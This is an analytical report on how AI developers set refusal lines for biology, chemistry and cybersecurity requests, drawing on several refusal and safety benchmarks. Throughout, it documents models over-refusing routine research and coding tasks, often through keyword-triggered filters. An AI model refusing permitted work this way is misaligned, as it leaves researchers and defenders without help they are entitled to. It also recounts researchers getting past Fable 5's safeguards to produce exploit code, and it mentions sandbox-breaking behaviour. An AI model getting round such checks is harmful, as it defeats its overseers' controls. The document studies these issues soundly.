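The study gives one combined score for the two tiers, but it also lists the prompts that four Claude models wrongly answered, so the tiers can be scored separately. Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered 18 of the 249 top-tier prompts (7.2%) and 4 of the 149 middle-tier prompts (2.7%). Sonnet 4.6 answered 11 (4.4%) and 3 (2.0%). Both models were slightly more permissive with the more dangerous material.

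The reason is a single top-tier theme of 12 prompts, which SecureBio leaves unnamed for safety. Opus 4.8 answered ten of them, and without that theme its top-tier figure falls to 3.4%. Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12, and none refused more than half. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot, which is probably right, but developers may instead have considered the topic and disagreed with SecureBio about the danger. The models also agreed little on what to refuse, as only 10 of the 398 prompts were reliably refused by every model.

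The lines also change over time. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July with the same prompts and grading, and three had changed a good deal within two months.

| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini's rise coincided with a switch to filters outside the model, which accounted for none of its refusals in May and nearly all of them in July. The four models' scores on the open tier hardly changed, so Google made Gemini much stricter on dangerous prompts while barely affecting harmless ones. Any published score for a model's safeguards may be out of date within weeks.

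#### Subject or detail?

BioTIER also gives a rough picture of the kind of line each developer has drawn. Most of the variation between models was in how often they refused. The next largest pattern, which accounted for about 10% of the variation, was related to whether a prompt was practical or conceptual. Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, unlike recent models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation was modest (*r* = 0.36), but the pattern fits Constantinides and Quick's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a routine question about a laboratory reagent.

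A model that refuses conceptual questions on a dangerous subject gives fewer partial answers about it, so it has less opportunity to leak hazardous capability, but it also turns away more people who only want a general understanding. In the open tier, Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while most of the 52 models answered over 98%.

Marshall and colleagues say these unnecessary refusals cluster near the boundary and do not reflect a broad restriction on biology. Their figures mostly support this. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 boundary prompts (38%), including four of the six on the history and diplomacy of biological weapons. But it also refused 10 of the 84 prompts on ordinary biology, which covered subjects such as protein engineering and stem cells. That is about one prompt in eight, a high rate for a working biologist.

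None of these scores measures leakage, because BioTIER records whether a model gives the requested information without checking whether the answer is correct or useful. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95% of the prompts that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, but some of those answers may have been wrong. Marshall and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on access to information and plan to grade answer quality next.

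### Do refusals follow the danger or the wording?

BioTIER consists of single questions, but scientists increasingly give AI models whole tasks, using agent software that lets a model open files, run programs and work through many steps. Wintermute and colleagues tested this kind of work with BioSecBench-Refusal, their benchmark of legitimate and fictional research tasks. They tested 16 pairings of model and agent software, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and each pairing attempted every task three times.

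Wintermute and colleagues found that nearly every pairing refused routine work more often than hazardous work, and even the strictest pairing missed more than a third of the hazards. The routine tasks came from published research. One resembles work on antivenoms and so mentions a toxin. In the fictional tasks, a model can find the hazard only by analysing the biology.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on the surface wording of a request. They rely partly on a correlation (*r* = 0.91) between how often each pairing refused routine tasks and how often it refused hazardous ones. But differences in developers' strictness could also produce that correlation, because a stricter developer's models would refuse more of both kinds of task, whatever triggers the refusals. The better evidence is that routine tasks drew more refusals than hazardous ones. General strictness cannot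 explain that difference, but alarming vocabulary can, because the routine tasks contained more of it.

The source of the refusals also supports the claim. GPT-5.5 itself declined only 4% of routine tasks, but OpenAI's filters blocked another 40% before the model could work on them. A filter that acts on the request alone must rely almost entirely on its wording.

When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge from the biology whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok models correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The researchers treat this as a promising early sign. However, in one pairing GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks on its own judgement, compared with 4% when asked to do the work. At least in this test, asking the model to look for danger mostly made it more suspicious in general.

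The routine and hazardous tasks also differed in subject and difficulty, which makes them hard to compare. Weidener and colleagues addressed this in RefusalBench with 47 groups of three prompts that keep the task framing constant and vary only the biological risk. Nine models on their leaderboard refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on the harmless ones ranged from 3% to 91%. A high refusal rate on dangerous prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell dangerous requests from ordinary science.

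The model at 91% was Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In BioTIER, it answered about 98% or more of the harmless prompts and refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous ones, so it looks permissive there but extremely cautious on the other benchmark. The two benchmarks used different prompts and testing conditions, and either could be responsible for the gap. Until someone explains it, it would be unwise to treat a score on any one benchmark as a property of the model.

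### The cost to researchers

SecureBio considers over-refusal a minority problem because nearly all models answer nearly all of its harmless prompts. But Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, told LatchBio that with the leading models, "my daily experience is one of frustration".

Both could be right, because they describe different users. BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, like a student's questions, while the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are closer to a professional's daily work. A line based on actionable detail will always restrict professionals more than students, because professionals already know the concepts and need help with the practical part.

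SecureBio also disagrees with Wintermute and colleagues about what is harmless. Wintermute and colleagues call a task routine if it reflects published research, and they acknowledge that many such tasks have a dual-use character. SecureBio would probably put some of them in its middle tier, for tasks a model should refuse unless it knows the user is a verified researcher. Refusing those tasks would then count as a mistake on Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark and as correct on SecureBio's. Wintermute and colleagues accept that an ideal model might refuse some routine tasks, but they argue that doing so sets a stricter standard than the journal that published the work applied.

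Refusals do more damage when a model works through a long task, because one refusal can stop all of it. If a task has ten steps and the model has a 4% chance of refusing at each, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. Even this low refusal rate would stop about a third of such tasks.

Refusals can also change which model is most useful. In *BioSecBench-Function*, a LatchBio test of 111 tasks about the function of biological sequences and structures, Claude Opus 5 led on one measure of accuracy with 50.3%. When refusals counted as failures, xAI's Grok 4.6 led with 44.1%. LatchBio says other models' safeguards often lead them to refuse harmless work, such as designing personalised cancer vaccines, and that it found no mistaken refusals by Grok 4.6. Grok relies mainly on the model's own behaviour, while the others rely much more on separate moderation.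 That fits the finding that filters cause most refusals, and suggests that developers could avoid at least some refusals of harmless work without changing where they draw the line.

With perfect filters, OpenAI's policy would still withhold troubleshooting help that honest biologists also need. SecureBio, like OpenAI, would address this by verifying researchers and giving them more help.

### Chemistry

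Much less is public about chemistry. OpenAI assesses biological and chemical risk together and describes its safeguards under a joint heading, but the three categories in the GPT-5 system card are all biological. The high-risk category covers only self-replicating agents, which excludes chemical weapons. BioTIER and the Astra safeguards both cover toxins, where biology and chemistry overlap. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemical, radiological and nuclear subjects. Marshall and colleagues expect the tiers to suit these subjects, since chemistry also has a small amount of dangerous knowledge within a much larger body of legitimate work.

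The tiers may carry over from biology to chemistry, but the line might not fall in the same place. A very small amount of a virus can cause a catastrophe because it can spread from person to person after its release, while the harm from a chemical depends far more on how much someone can make and deliver. A policy that sorts topics by the worst possible outcome would therefore put fewer chemical topics in its top tier. If it also considered how many people could carry out an attack, it might put more of them there.

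The evidence on tacit knowledge supports greater caution in chemistry than in biology. The staff of a Soviet plant could not produce anthrax from full written protocols, whereas the Norwegian bomber described by Brent and McKelvey managed complex chemical syntheses. These are only two cases, and the tasks were very different. But if written instructions take a novice further in chemistry, withholding detail prevents more harm there, and each mistake by the model does more harm.

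General answers may also be less safe in chemistry than in biology. Much of the public information about dangerous chemicals exists to prevent accidents, so it tells people plainly what to avoid. Such a warning is short and contains no procedure, so it would pass as a high-level answer, yet it can name the hazard an attacker was looking for. Refusing to give it would endanger people who handle chemicals at work or at home, who greatly outnumber attackers. A developer that applied its biology rule unchanged to chemistry could therefore end up with more leakage, or with refusals that make ordinary people less safe.

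Testing has not shown how large either problem is. BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal do not cover general chemistry, but Marshall and colleagues cite a broader benchmark, FORTRESS, which pairs dangerous prompts with harmless ones across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, as well as political violence and other crimes.

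## Where is the line drawn in cybersecurity?

Growing a pathogen takes laboratory work even with full instructions, whereas someone with a working program only has to run it. Computer security is largely about *vulnerabilities*, flaws that let a person make software do something its owner did not intend. AI models can now write both *exploits*, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, and *patches*, which are changes to the software that remove the vulnerability.

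### Why withholding detail works differently for code

A biology answer without operational detail still gives an overview, which is all many people want. In cybersecurity, leaving out that detail would ruin most answers to honest questions. A programmer who asks a model to check code needs to know which line is wrong and how to fix it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, explains that the ability to identify a vulnerability helps both attackers trying to exploit it and defenders trying to patch it first.

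A policy that withheld everything actionable would also withhold patches, because a patch is working code. In cybersecurity, developers mostly distinguish between defensive and offensive detail instead of using the line they draw in biology, but defensive and offensive detail overlap a great deal.

Mistakes also set an attacker back less in cybersecurity than in laboratory work, where a failed experiment might waste weeks. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that novices cannot tell when a model's guidance is wrong. That objection is weaker when the guidance is a program, because novices can run it on a test machine and see what happens.

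The last difference is that a model working as an agent can do the job itself. A partial answer is then a partly finished job, in which the agent finds and fixes a flaw but stops before writing an exploit, when it may already have done most of an attacker's work. With agents, the number of code reviews also matters. One review is usually harmless, but a thousand reviews of other people's software could produce a stock of previously unknown flaws, even if each review looks like ordinary maintenance.

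### What GPT-6 Astra will and won't do

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore seems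 to be based mainly on OpenAI's own experiments.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra's general release performs defensive tasks such as secure code review and patching but refuses to create *proof-of-concept exploits*. These are programs that show a vulnerability is real by using it, usually harmlessly. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a more permissive version called Daybreak Blue. The percentages in the table are the shares of test tasks that Astra completed.

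| Task | General release | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities | Allows code review and patching | 100% |
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (authorised mock attacks) | 7.4% | 76.9% |

OpenAI's monitors also stop unvetted users from running large automated searches for vulnerabilities or combining several exploits into one attack. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, Astra completed only 3.5% of requests, even with Daybreak Blue. Many of those requests presumably fall outside authorised defence.

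Defenders, too, use the kind of proof-of-concept exploits that OpenAI withholds, to check whether a flaw is really dangerous and to decide what to fix first. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that these capabilities can help defenders but could also make attackers more effective without the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The best argument for drawing the line at exploits is that attackers need them more than defenders do. A defender can usually patch a flaw without first exploiting it, while an attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit to use it.

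Fortune (2026) reported that Astra complied with 8.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation. Those requests were designed to defeat the model's safeguards, and OpenAI ran them without its additional filters. The figure therefore measures policy violations under attack, not leakage from answers that the policy permits.

### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, are built on the same model. Fable 5 is for the public and has much stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block risky exchanges. After a suspension in June, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to distinguish.

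| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, authorised mock attacks, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools already can | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
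| Benign | Fixing known vulnerabilities, debugging, incident response, high-level descriptions of attacks | Allow |

Prohibited tasks offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. High-risk tasks are part of many security professionals' daily work, and Anthropic says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission. Its *Usage Policy* likewise bans finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation but allows the same research on systems the user owns or has permission to test. A classifier usually cannot verify permission, so it has to classify requests by the task involved.

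The rule on finding vulnerabilities is unusual because it refers directly to uplift. To apply it exactly, a classifier would need information about what every other widely available model can find. The uplift from finding a given vulnerability also changes with time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model (one whose safeguards a user has bypassed) that finds Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Anthropic's proposed severity scale would treat this as serious just before the flaw became public, but as no gain today, when every scanner detects it.

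Anthropic has since loosened the rule. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5 is allowed to search source code, the human-readable form of a program, for vulnerabilities, but not to scan compiled programs for them. Anthropic extended the source code permission to Fable 5.1. It may have loosened the rule because other models had caught up, or because it decided that the stricter rule's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. If every developer relaxes its rules whenever its competitors' models improve, the result is the "boiling frog" problem, in which safeguards weaken through steps too small to cause alarm.

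By October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that all users could use its general models to review code, patch known issues and find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. Fable 5's published categories had listed reverse-engineering malware as benign, so an honest analyst could follow the rules and still be blocked.

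Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's classifiers stop a request, the software passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with its own safeguards. The user gets less than full help because a weaker model answers, not because details are removed from the answer. If people could already get equally good answers elsewhere, the weaker model's answer adds little uplift, even when it is specific.

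Google's approach is harder to compare task by task. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for cyber misuse, which classify models, not individual answers, by how dangerous they are. Google says it limits abuse of Gemini with classifiers, protections inside the model and bans on malicious accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic use much the same tools, but a security researcher cannot tell from this list whether Gemini will, for example, confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

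### When a fix gives away the flaw

Suppose a model reviews a program, finds a vulnerability nobody knew about and writes a patch. This is the defensive work that OpenAI and Anthropic want to allow, and the reply contains no exploit. But a patch changes the faulty code, so anyone who reads it can see roughly where the flaw was and knows that unpatched copies still have it.

If the asker wrote the program and nobody else uses it, knowing about the flaw hardly matters, because installing the patch makes that knowledge useless. If millions of people use the program, the asker knows about a way in before its maintainers do. An honest asker would report it, but a dishonest one now has the most valuable part of an attack, from an answer that broke no content rule.

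Anthropic's permission covers a user's *own* source code. If a model could check ownership, that limit would keep most answers in the harmless case. Having the source code is fair evidence of owning commercial software, since outsiders usually have only the compiled program, but it is no evidence of owning open-source software, whose code anyone can download.

OpenAI's conduct shows that even information as high-level as a product's name can be sensitive. After testing the browser and an operating system, it reported the vulnerabilities to the maintainers but withheld the products' names and the technical details from the public, because some systems might still be unpatched.

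#### From patch to exploit

ExploitBench, a public benchmark, comes close to testing what someone can do with a patch. A model tries to build exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code. For each one, it receives a short description, the patch, and the software before and after the patch. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning effort.

That score probably overstates the danger. It combines the results of five attempts per vulnerability, and OpenAI suspects that Astra had memorized some of the older flaws. In one case the model failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. Astra still did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

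However, knowing about a flaw does not always lead to an attack. Another benchmark, ExploitGym, provides a description of each vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and gives credit only for a complete exploit. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4%. These results show what Astra can do when OpenAI allows the attempt. The general release is supposed to refuse to build exploits, so an attacker who had obtained a patch from it would need other tools or their own skill to build the exploit.

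Neither benchmark measures how soon real attacks follow real fixes. Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and security staff have long called the next day "Exploit Wednesday", but the nickname is evidence only that they worry about such attacks. In OpenAI's operating-system test, which is a rough guide to what is now possible, Astra took less than 12 hours to find unknown vulnerabilities and turn one into a working exploit. Someone starting from a published patch could skip much of the search, and many organisations take longer than 12 hours to install an update.

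Attackers have begun to use AI for this kind of work. Google says it has identified the first exploit for an unknown vulnerability that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Google says the attacker planned to use the exploit in a wide-scale attack, which Google may have prevented.

#### The case for disclosure

Anthropic says it blocks exploit generation while still allowing much vulnerability finding because attackers can sometimes build exploits from patches or public reports. It adds that the security community and the US government have long considered responsible disclosure worthwhile, because a report of a flaw helps the people who can repair it more than it helps attackers. Victorian defenders of open discussion about locks made a similar argument.

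But responsible disclosure normally means telling the maintainers privately first so that they can prepare a fix, whereas a model's findings go to whoever asked for them. The old argument supports letting models find flaws for people who will report or repair them, but it is much weaker when an anonymous user is examining someone else's software.

### Do the limits hurt defenders more than attackers?

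Security researchers began complaining within days of Fable 5's release. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force said it rejected anything even indirectly connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards, which seemed to react to keywords. Сизов (2026) reported both complaints in the Ukrainian-language article *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, drawing on TechCrunch's coverage.

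Anthropic had expected some of this. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and it had made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. OpenAI likewise warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends and could interrupt legitimate defensive work.

The dispute that took Fable 5 offline in June shows how such a margin can grow without much benefit. Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and had it identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic then found that older and less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration. It still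 trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, then, the fix interrupted more legitimate programming to withhold something attackers could get from several other models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check the comparison.

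During the suspension, about 100 security leaders made the broader complaint that it disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They were objecting to a government ban on the whole model, which hurt defenders much more than a refusal to write exploits does. But their reasoning still applies to content rules wherever a freely available model is good enough for the attacker's purpose.

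The complaint that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers applies less well to tasks only the strongest models can do. If Astra can break into a well-protected system and no open-weight model can, refusing to help does hinder attackers. The complaint is therefore most persuasive about routine work, such as writing secure code or finding flaws that ordinary scanners detect. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the same restriction slows each side, so the complaint remains a plausible argument.

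Anthropic's later releases give the researchers some support. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that early tests of Fable 5.2 showed a 55% drop in blocked requests and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards no weaker than the previous model's. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks prevented no harm.

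### Which answers help without any code?

Many partial answers in cybersecurity probably provide very little uplift. Textbooks explain common types of vulnerability and the news covers famous attacks, and Anthropic puts explanations of both in its benign category. Advice on configuring a firewall is also easy to find. Even a detailed patch for a program that only its author uses gives an attacker almost nothing.

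Some much shorter answers could be more useful than pages of code. The most useful is probably the location of an unreported flaw in a widely used product. A yes or no on whether a known bug is exploitable could also save an expert days of work on a dead end. Anthropic seems to recognise this, because it lists validating vulnerabilities among the tasks for vetted users. Advice on which of several weaknesses to pursue, or why an attempt failed, could be just as useful.

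As in biology, these answers mostly help people who already have skills. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this. The criteria include whether the output speeds up experts as well as helping novices, and the score is lower if someone needs expertise to pick out the outputs that work. A skilled attacker who learns where an unknown flaw is can write the exploit alone or ask an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

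## Is a high-level answer safe on its own?

OpenAI assumes in its biology policy that a general answer to a risky question is much safer than a detailed one. Uppaal and colleagues' results on the OpenSafeIntent benchmark cast doubt on this, since high-level answers scored about as badly as direct ones. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task scored far better.

GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question changed the task in this way. An overview of how firing circuits work would have addressed the original task without the detail.

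### One task, three purposes

Most safety benchmarks collect harmless and harmful prompts separately. The harmful ones may then be longer or more technical, and a model that reacts to those features will look as if it is responding to intent. Uppaal and colleagues instead wrote 115 sets of seven prompts, 805 in total. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious request about the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use request. A set about locks might include requests from a homeowner who is locked out, someone who asks how people open such locks but gives no reason, and someone who wants to break into a neighbour's house.

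The sets cover seven kinds of harm. Two, hazardous substances and computer intrusion, are close to the subjects of the policies above. The others are physical violence, harassment, fraud, misuse of private data and evading detection. The sets also cover six kinds of task, such as explaining, planning and troubleshooting. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, starting from an existing collection of unsafe ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each set stayed on one task. Four computer science undergraduates then reviewed the sets and, on average, accepted 97.8% of the dual-use prompts as having both an innocent and a harmful use.

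Twenty models answered the prompts, ranging from GPT-5.4 to a Qwen model with four billion parameters. None was as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every reply for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and for severity of harm, from 0 to 3. Uppaal and colleagues used the harm score to label each reply safe or unsafe. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 20 models, so it graded its own replies. Weidener and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in RefusalBench by choosing judges from companies whose models they were not testing.

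### Mean safety and triplet safety

Uppaal and colleagues summarise the verdicts in two ways. *Mean safety* is the share of all replies that are safe. *Triplet safety* is the share of sets in which the replies to the benign, dual-use and malicious requests are all safe. If *b*, *d* and *m* are 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, and there are *N* sets, then

mean safety = Σ(*b* + *d* + *m*) / 3*N*

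triplet safety = Σ(*b* × *d* × *m*) / *N*

Two models can tie on the first measure and differ widely on the second, as in this invented example with four tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: safe replies | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Task 2: safe replies | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Task 3: safe replies | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Task 4: safe replies | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mean safety | 9/12 = 75% | 9/12 = 75% |
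| Triplet safety | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |

The real results showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, had comparable mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, with its failures concentrated in fewer tasks.

Triplet safety measures consistency well, but a higher score does not always mean a safer model. Model A helps with the openly malicious version of Task 1, yet it scores 50 points higher than Model B, whose three mistakes might all be on ambiguous requests, where a mistake is easier to forgive.

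The benchmark also measures *utility*, which is helpfulness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, multiplied by the safety verdict. This resembles the reward in OpenAI's training, except that any reply the grader calls unsafe scores zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility, 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. Where a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. So a safe reply to a dual-use request can be almost as useful as a reply to a harmless one, although the tasks where models answered both versions safely were probably the easier ones.

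### Abstracting the answer or recasting the task

Uppaal and colleagues sorted replies to dual-use requests into four groups to see which kinds were risky. Refusals were too rare to analyse, so the table gives averages across models for the other three groups.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Graded unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.18% | 18.65% |
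| Direct answer to the original request | 21.60% | 52.06% |

A high-level answer to a question about opening locks might explain why cheap locks are weak, while a recast answer might give detailed advice on choosing a lock that resists picking. The recast answer can include any amount of detail because the detail serves a different purpose.

Uppaal and colleagues conclude that removing the procedure from an answer does not necessarily remove the risk. An abstract answer still addresses the risky question as asked, and it can convey how something works, where it is weak or which approach to take. For example, if someone asks how people get into concerts without a ticket, the high-level answer that some walk in with the caterers already gives them the whole plan.

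The example works because walking in with the caterers is easy. For fraud, harassment or evading detection, the idea is often most of what an attacker needs. Growing a pathogen is hard even for people who have the idea and the written protocol. The 58% figure is an average across all seven kinds of harm, and it could well be lower for laboratory biology and higher for fraud.

The results for each kind of harm don't settle whether a high-level answer is safe on its own. Triplet safety was lowest for private data and for hazardous agents, a category that includes poisons, toxic chemicals and biological agents. But many of the failures on hazardous agents may have come from the benign or malicious requests rather than the dual-use ones, because utility on the dual-use requests was high and an unsafe reply has no utility.

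The results by task type fit the explanation better. Triplet safety was highest for planning, where the user asks for steps, and significantly lower for explanation and troubleshooting. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that explanations and diagnoses help an attacker indirectly, by revealing how things work and why they fail. Another likely cause is that models have learned to be careful mainly when a request looks procedural.

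Some recast answers were also unsafe. Recast answers were so common that the unsafe ones made up about 30% of all unsafe replies, based on a rough multiplication of the figures in the table.

### Would the same request be safer in another form?

The comparison between 58% and 52% doesn't show that a model might as well answer directly, because each model chose how to answer each request rather than being assigned a kind of reply at random. Models may be more likely to give high-level answers when a request seems dangerous, which would concentrate those answers among the riskiest requests.

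A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that on risky requests, 70% of high-level answers and 90% of direct answers are unsafe, while on mild requests the figures are 20% and 30%. Suppose also that 80% of high-level answers go to risky requests, but only 35% of direct answers do. Overall, 60% of high-level answers are unsafe (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%), compared with 51% of direct answers (0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 30%). High-level answers look less safe overall because more of them go to risky requests, even though they are safer than direct answers on both kinds of request.

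The six-point gap is also small. Of the 115 original dual-use requests, 22% is about 25 replies per model, so six points is one or two replies. The safest conclusion is that high-level and direct answers did about equally badly.

The gap of almost 40 points between high-level and recast answers is too large to dismiss in this way, but it is also hard to interpret. Models may recast a request mainly when a safer version is easy to find, as it is for locks. The recast category is also defined as answers to a *safer* task, so whoever sorts the replies must first judge their safety. A reply that tried to switch to a safer task and failed might be put in another category, which would make recasting look better than it is.

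A cleaner experiment would have one model write a high-level, a recast and a direct answer to the same dual-use request, then grade all three without labels. This would hold the difficulty of the request constant. OpenSafeIntent's prompts would suit this test well. Until someone runs it, the results show that a high-level answer is not necessarily safe, but they do not rule out that making an answer more abstract reduces its risk.

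### What does "unsafe" mean here?

The verdicts also depend on the grader. To check it, Uppaal and colleagues had the four students score 120 prompts with replies from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Overall, the grader's harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.38 points on the four-level scale, about as much as one student differed from the other three (0.36). On dual-use requests, the grader's error rose to 0.78, compared with 0.56 for a student. People also disagreed most about these requests.

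On dual-use requests, the grader's scores were on average 0.71 points lower than the students'. This suggests that the grader did not inflate the 58% unsafe rate, and that the students would probably have called more replies unsafe. But the students may have been wrong, because they had no special knowledge of biology or weapons, and a person without expertise may find a commonplace fact alarming. Uppaal and colleagues also report the error by type of request and not by type of reply, so the grader could have underscored some kinds of answer more than others.

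Separate evidence suggests that AI models are poor at judging what an answer still contains. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) edited answers to biology questions in known ways and tested whether graders from three model families could tell which direction each change went. When the graders scored several criteria together, they were right between 36.1% and 59.4% of the time, far below the 90% standard Mahato had set in advance. They did better when they judged one criterion at a time and chose from ordered categories. OpenSafeIntent's grader is closer to this second method because it scores harm separately, on a scale of whole numbers. However, Mahato did not test whether graders can tell if a change matters to an attacker, which is harder than noticing that the answer has changed.

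Even a perfectly reliable grader needs a rule, and reasonable rules give different verdicts on high-level answers. The dual-use rule in *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, passes a reply if it stays conceptual and a bad actor would still have to supply all the key steps, but fails a reply that leaves a harmful actor "measurably closer to their goal". One sentence about which approach works can meet both conditions. The rule also fails incomplete answers that name a method precisely enough to narrow the attacker's search, so it treats some answers as dangerous even though they don't give a procedure.

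BioTIER and OpenSafeIntent both count against a rule that looks only at the level of detail, although they seem at first to contradict each other. In BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues put "high-level or commonly known information about risky topics" in the tier that models should never refuse. However, the specialists who wrote those prompts picked questions they considered safe, and they also put some conceptual questions in the top tier. On their view, whether a general answer is acceptable depends on the particular knowledge in it. For OpenSafeIntent, Uppaal and colleagues chose requests with a plausible misuse, so it is unsurprising that the general answers more often contained something worrying.

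A single harm score can also hide the difference between making a harmful aim seem legitimate and enabling it, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) scores separately. A reply can condemn a crime and still explain how to commit it, or accept the question calmly and reveal nothing useful. Uppaal and colleagues object to high-level answers partly because they preserve the "risky frame" of the request. If the grader was reacting to that frame, some of the 58% may reflect the answers' attitude more than their content, which is the only part that could leak capability.

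None of these scores measures uplift. High-level answers are the most likely to repeat information an attacker could easily find, so comparing answers with a web search could lower the apparent risk of high-level answers more than that of direct ones.

### The same request in different words

Rewording a dual-use request can change whether a model's reply is safe, which suggests that models do not apply a consistent standard for what is safe to say. Uppaal and colleagues compared the replies to five versions of each request. On average, all five replies were safe in 53.24% of sets, all five were unsafe in 21.39%, and some were safe and others unsafe in the remaining 25.37%.

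They read the mixed sets as a sign that behaviour near the boundary is sensitive to small changes in wording. That is plausible, but chance could also produce many of these sets. Most of the models ran at their default settings, where the same prompt can usually produce a different reply each time. If a model had a 5% chance of replying unsafely however the user phrased a request, about 23% of its five-reply sets would contain at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.95⁵). Running each version of a request several times would show how much of the variation comes from the wording. This matters for choosing a remedy, because training on more varied wordings would not help with random lapses, while a filter on the output might catch unsafe replies from either cause.

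Models also differed in how consistent their safe replies were. For GPT-5.4, the gap in utility between the best and worst reply in a set averaged 0.27, but only 0.08 among safe replies. Its safe replies were about equally useful, and the larger gap appeared only when unsafe replies were included. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.32, and still 0.23 among safe replies, so a user could get a much more or less useful safe answer depending on phrasing or luck.

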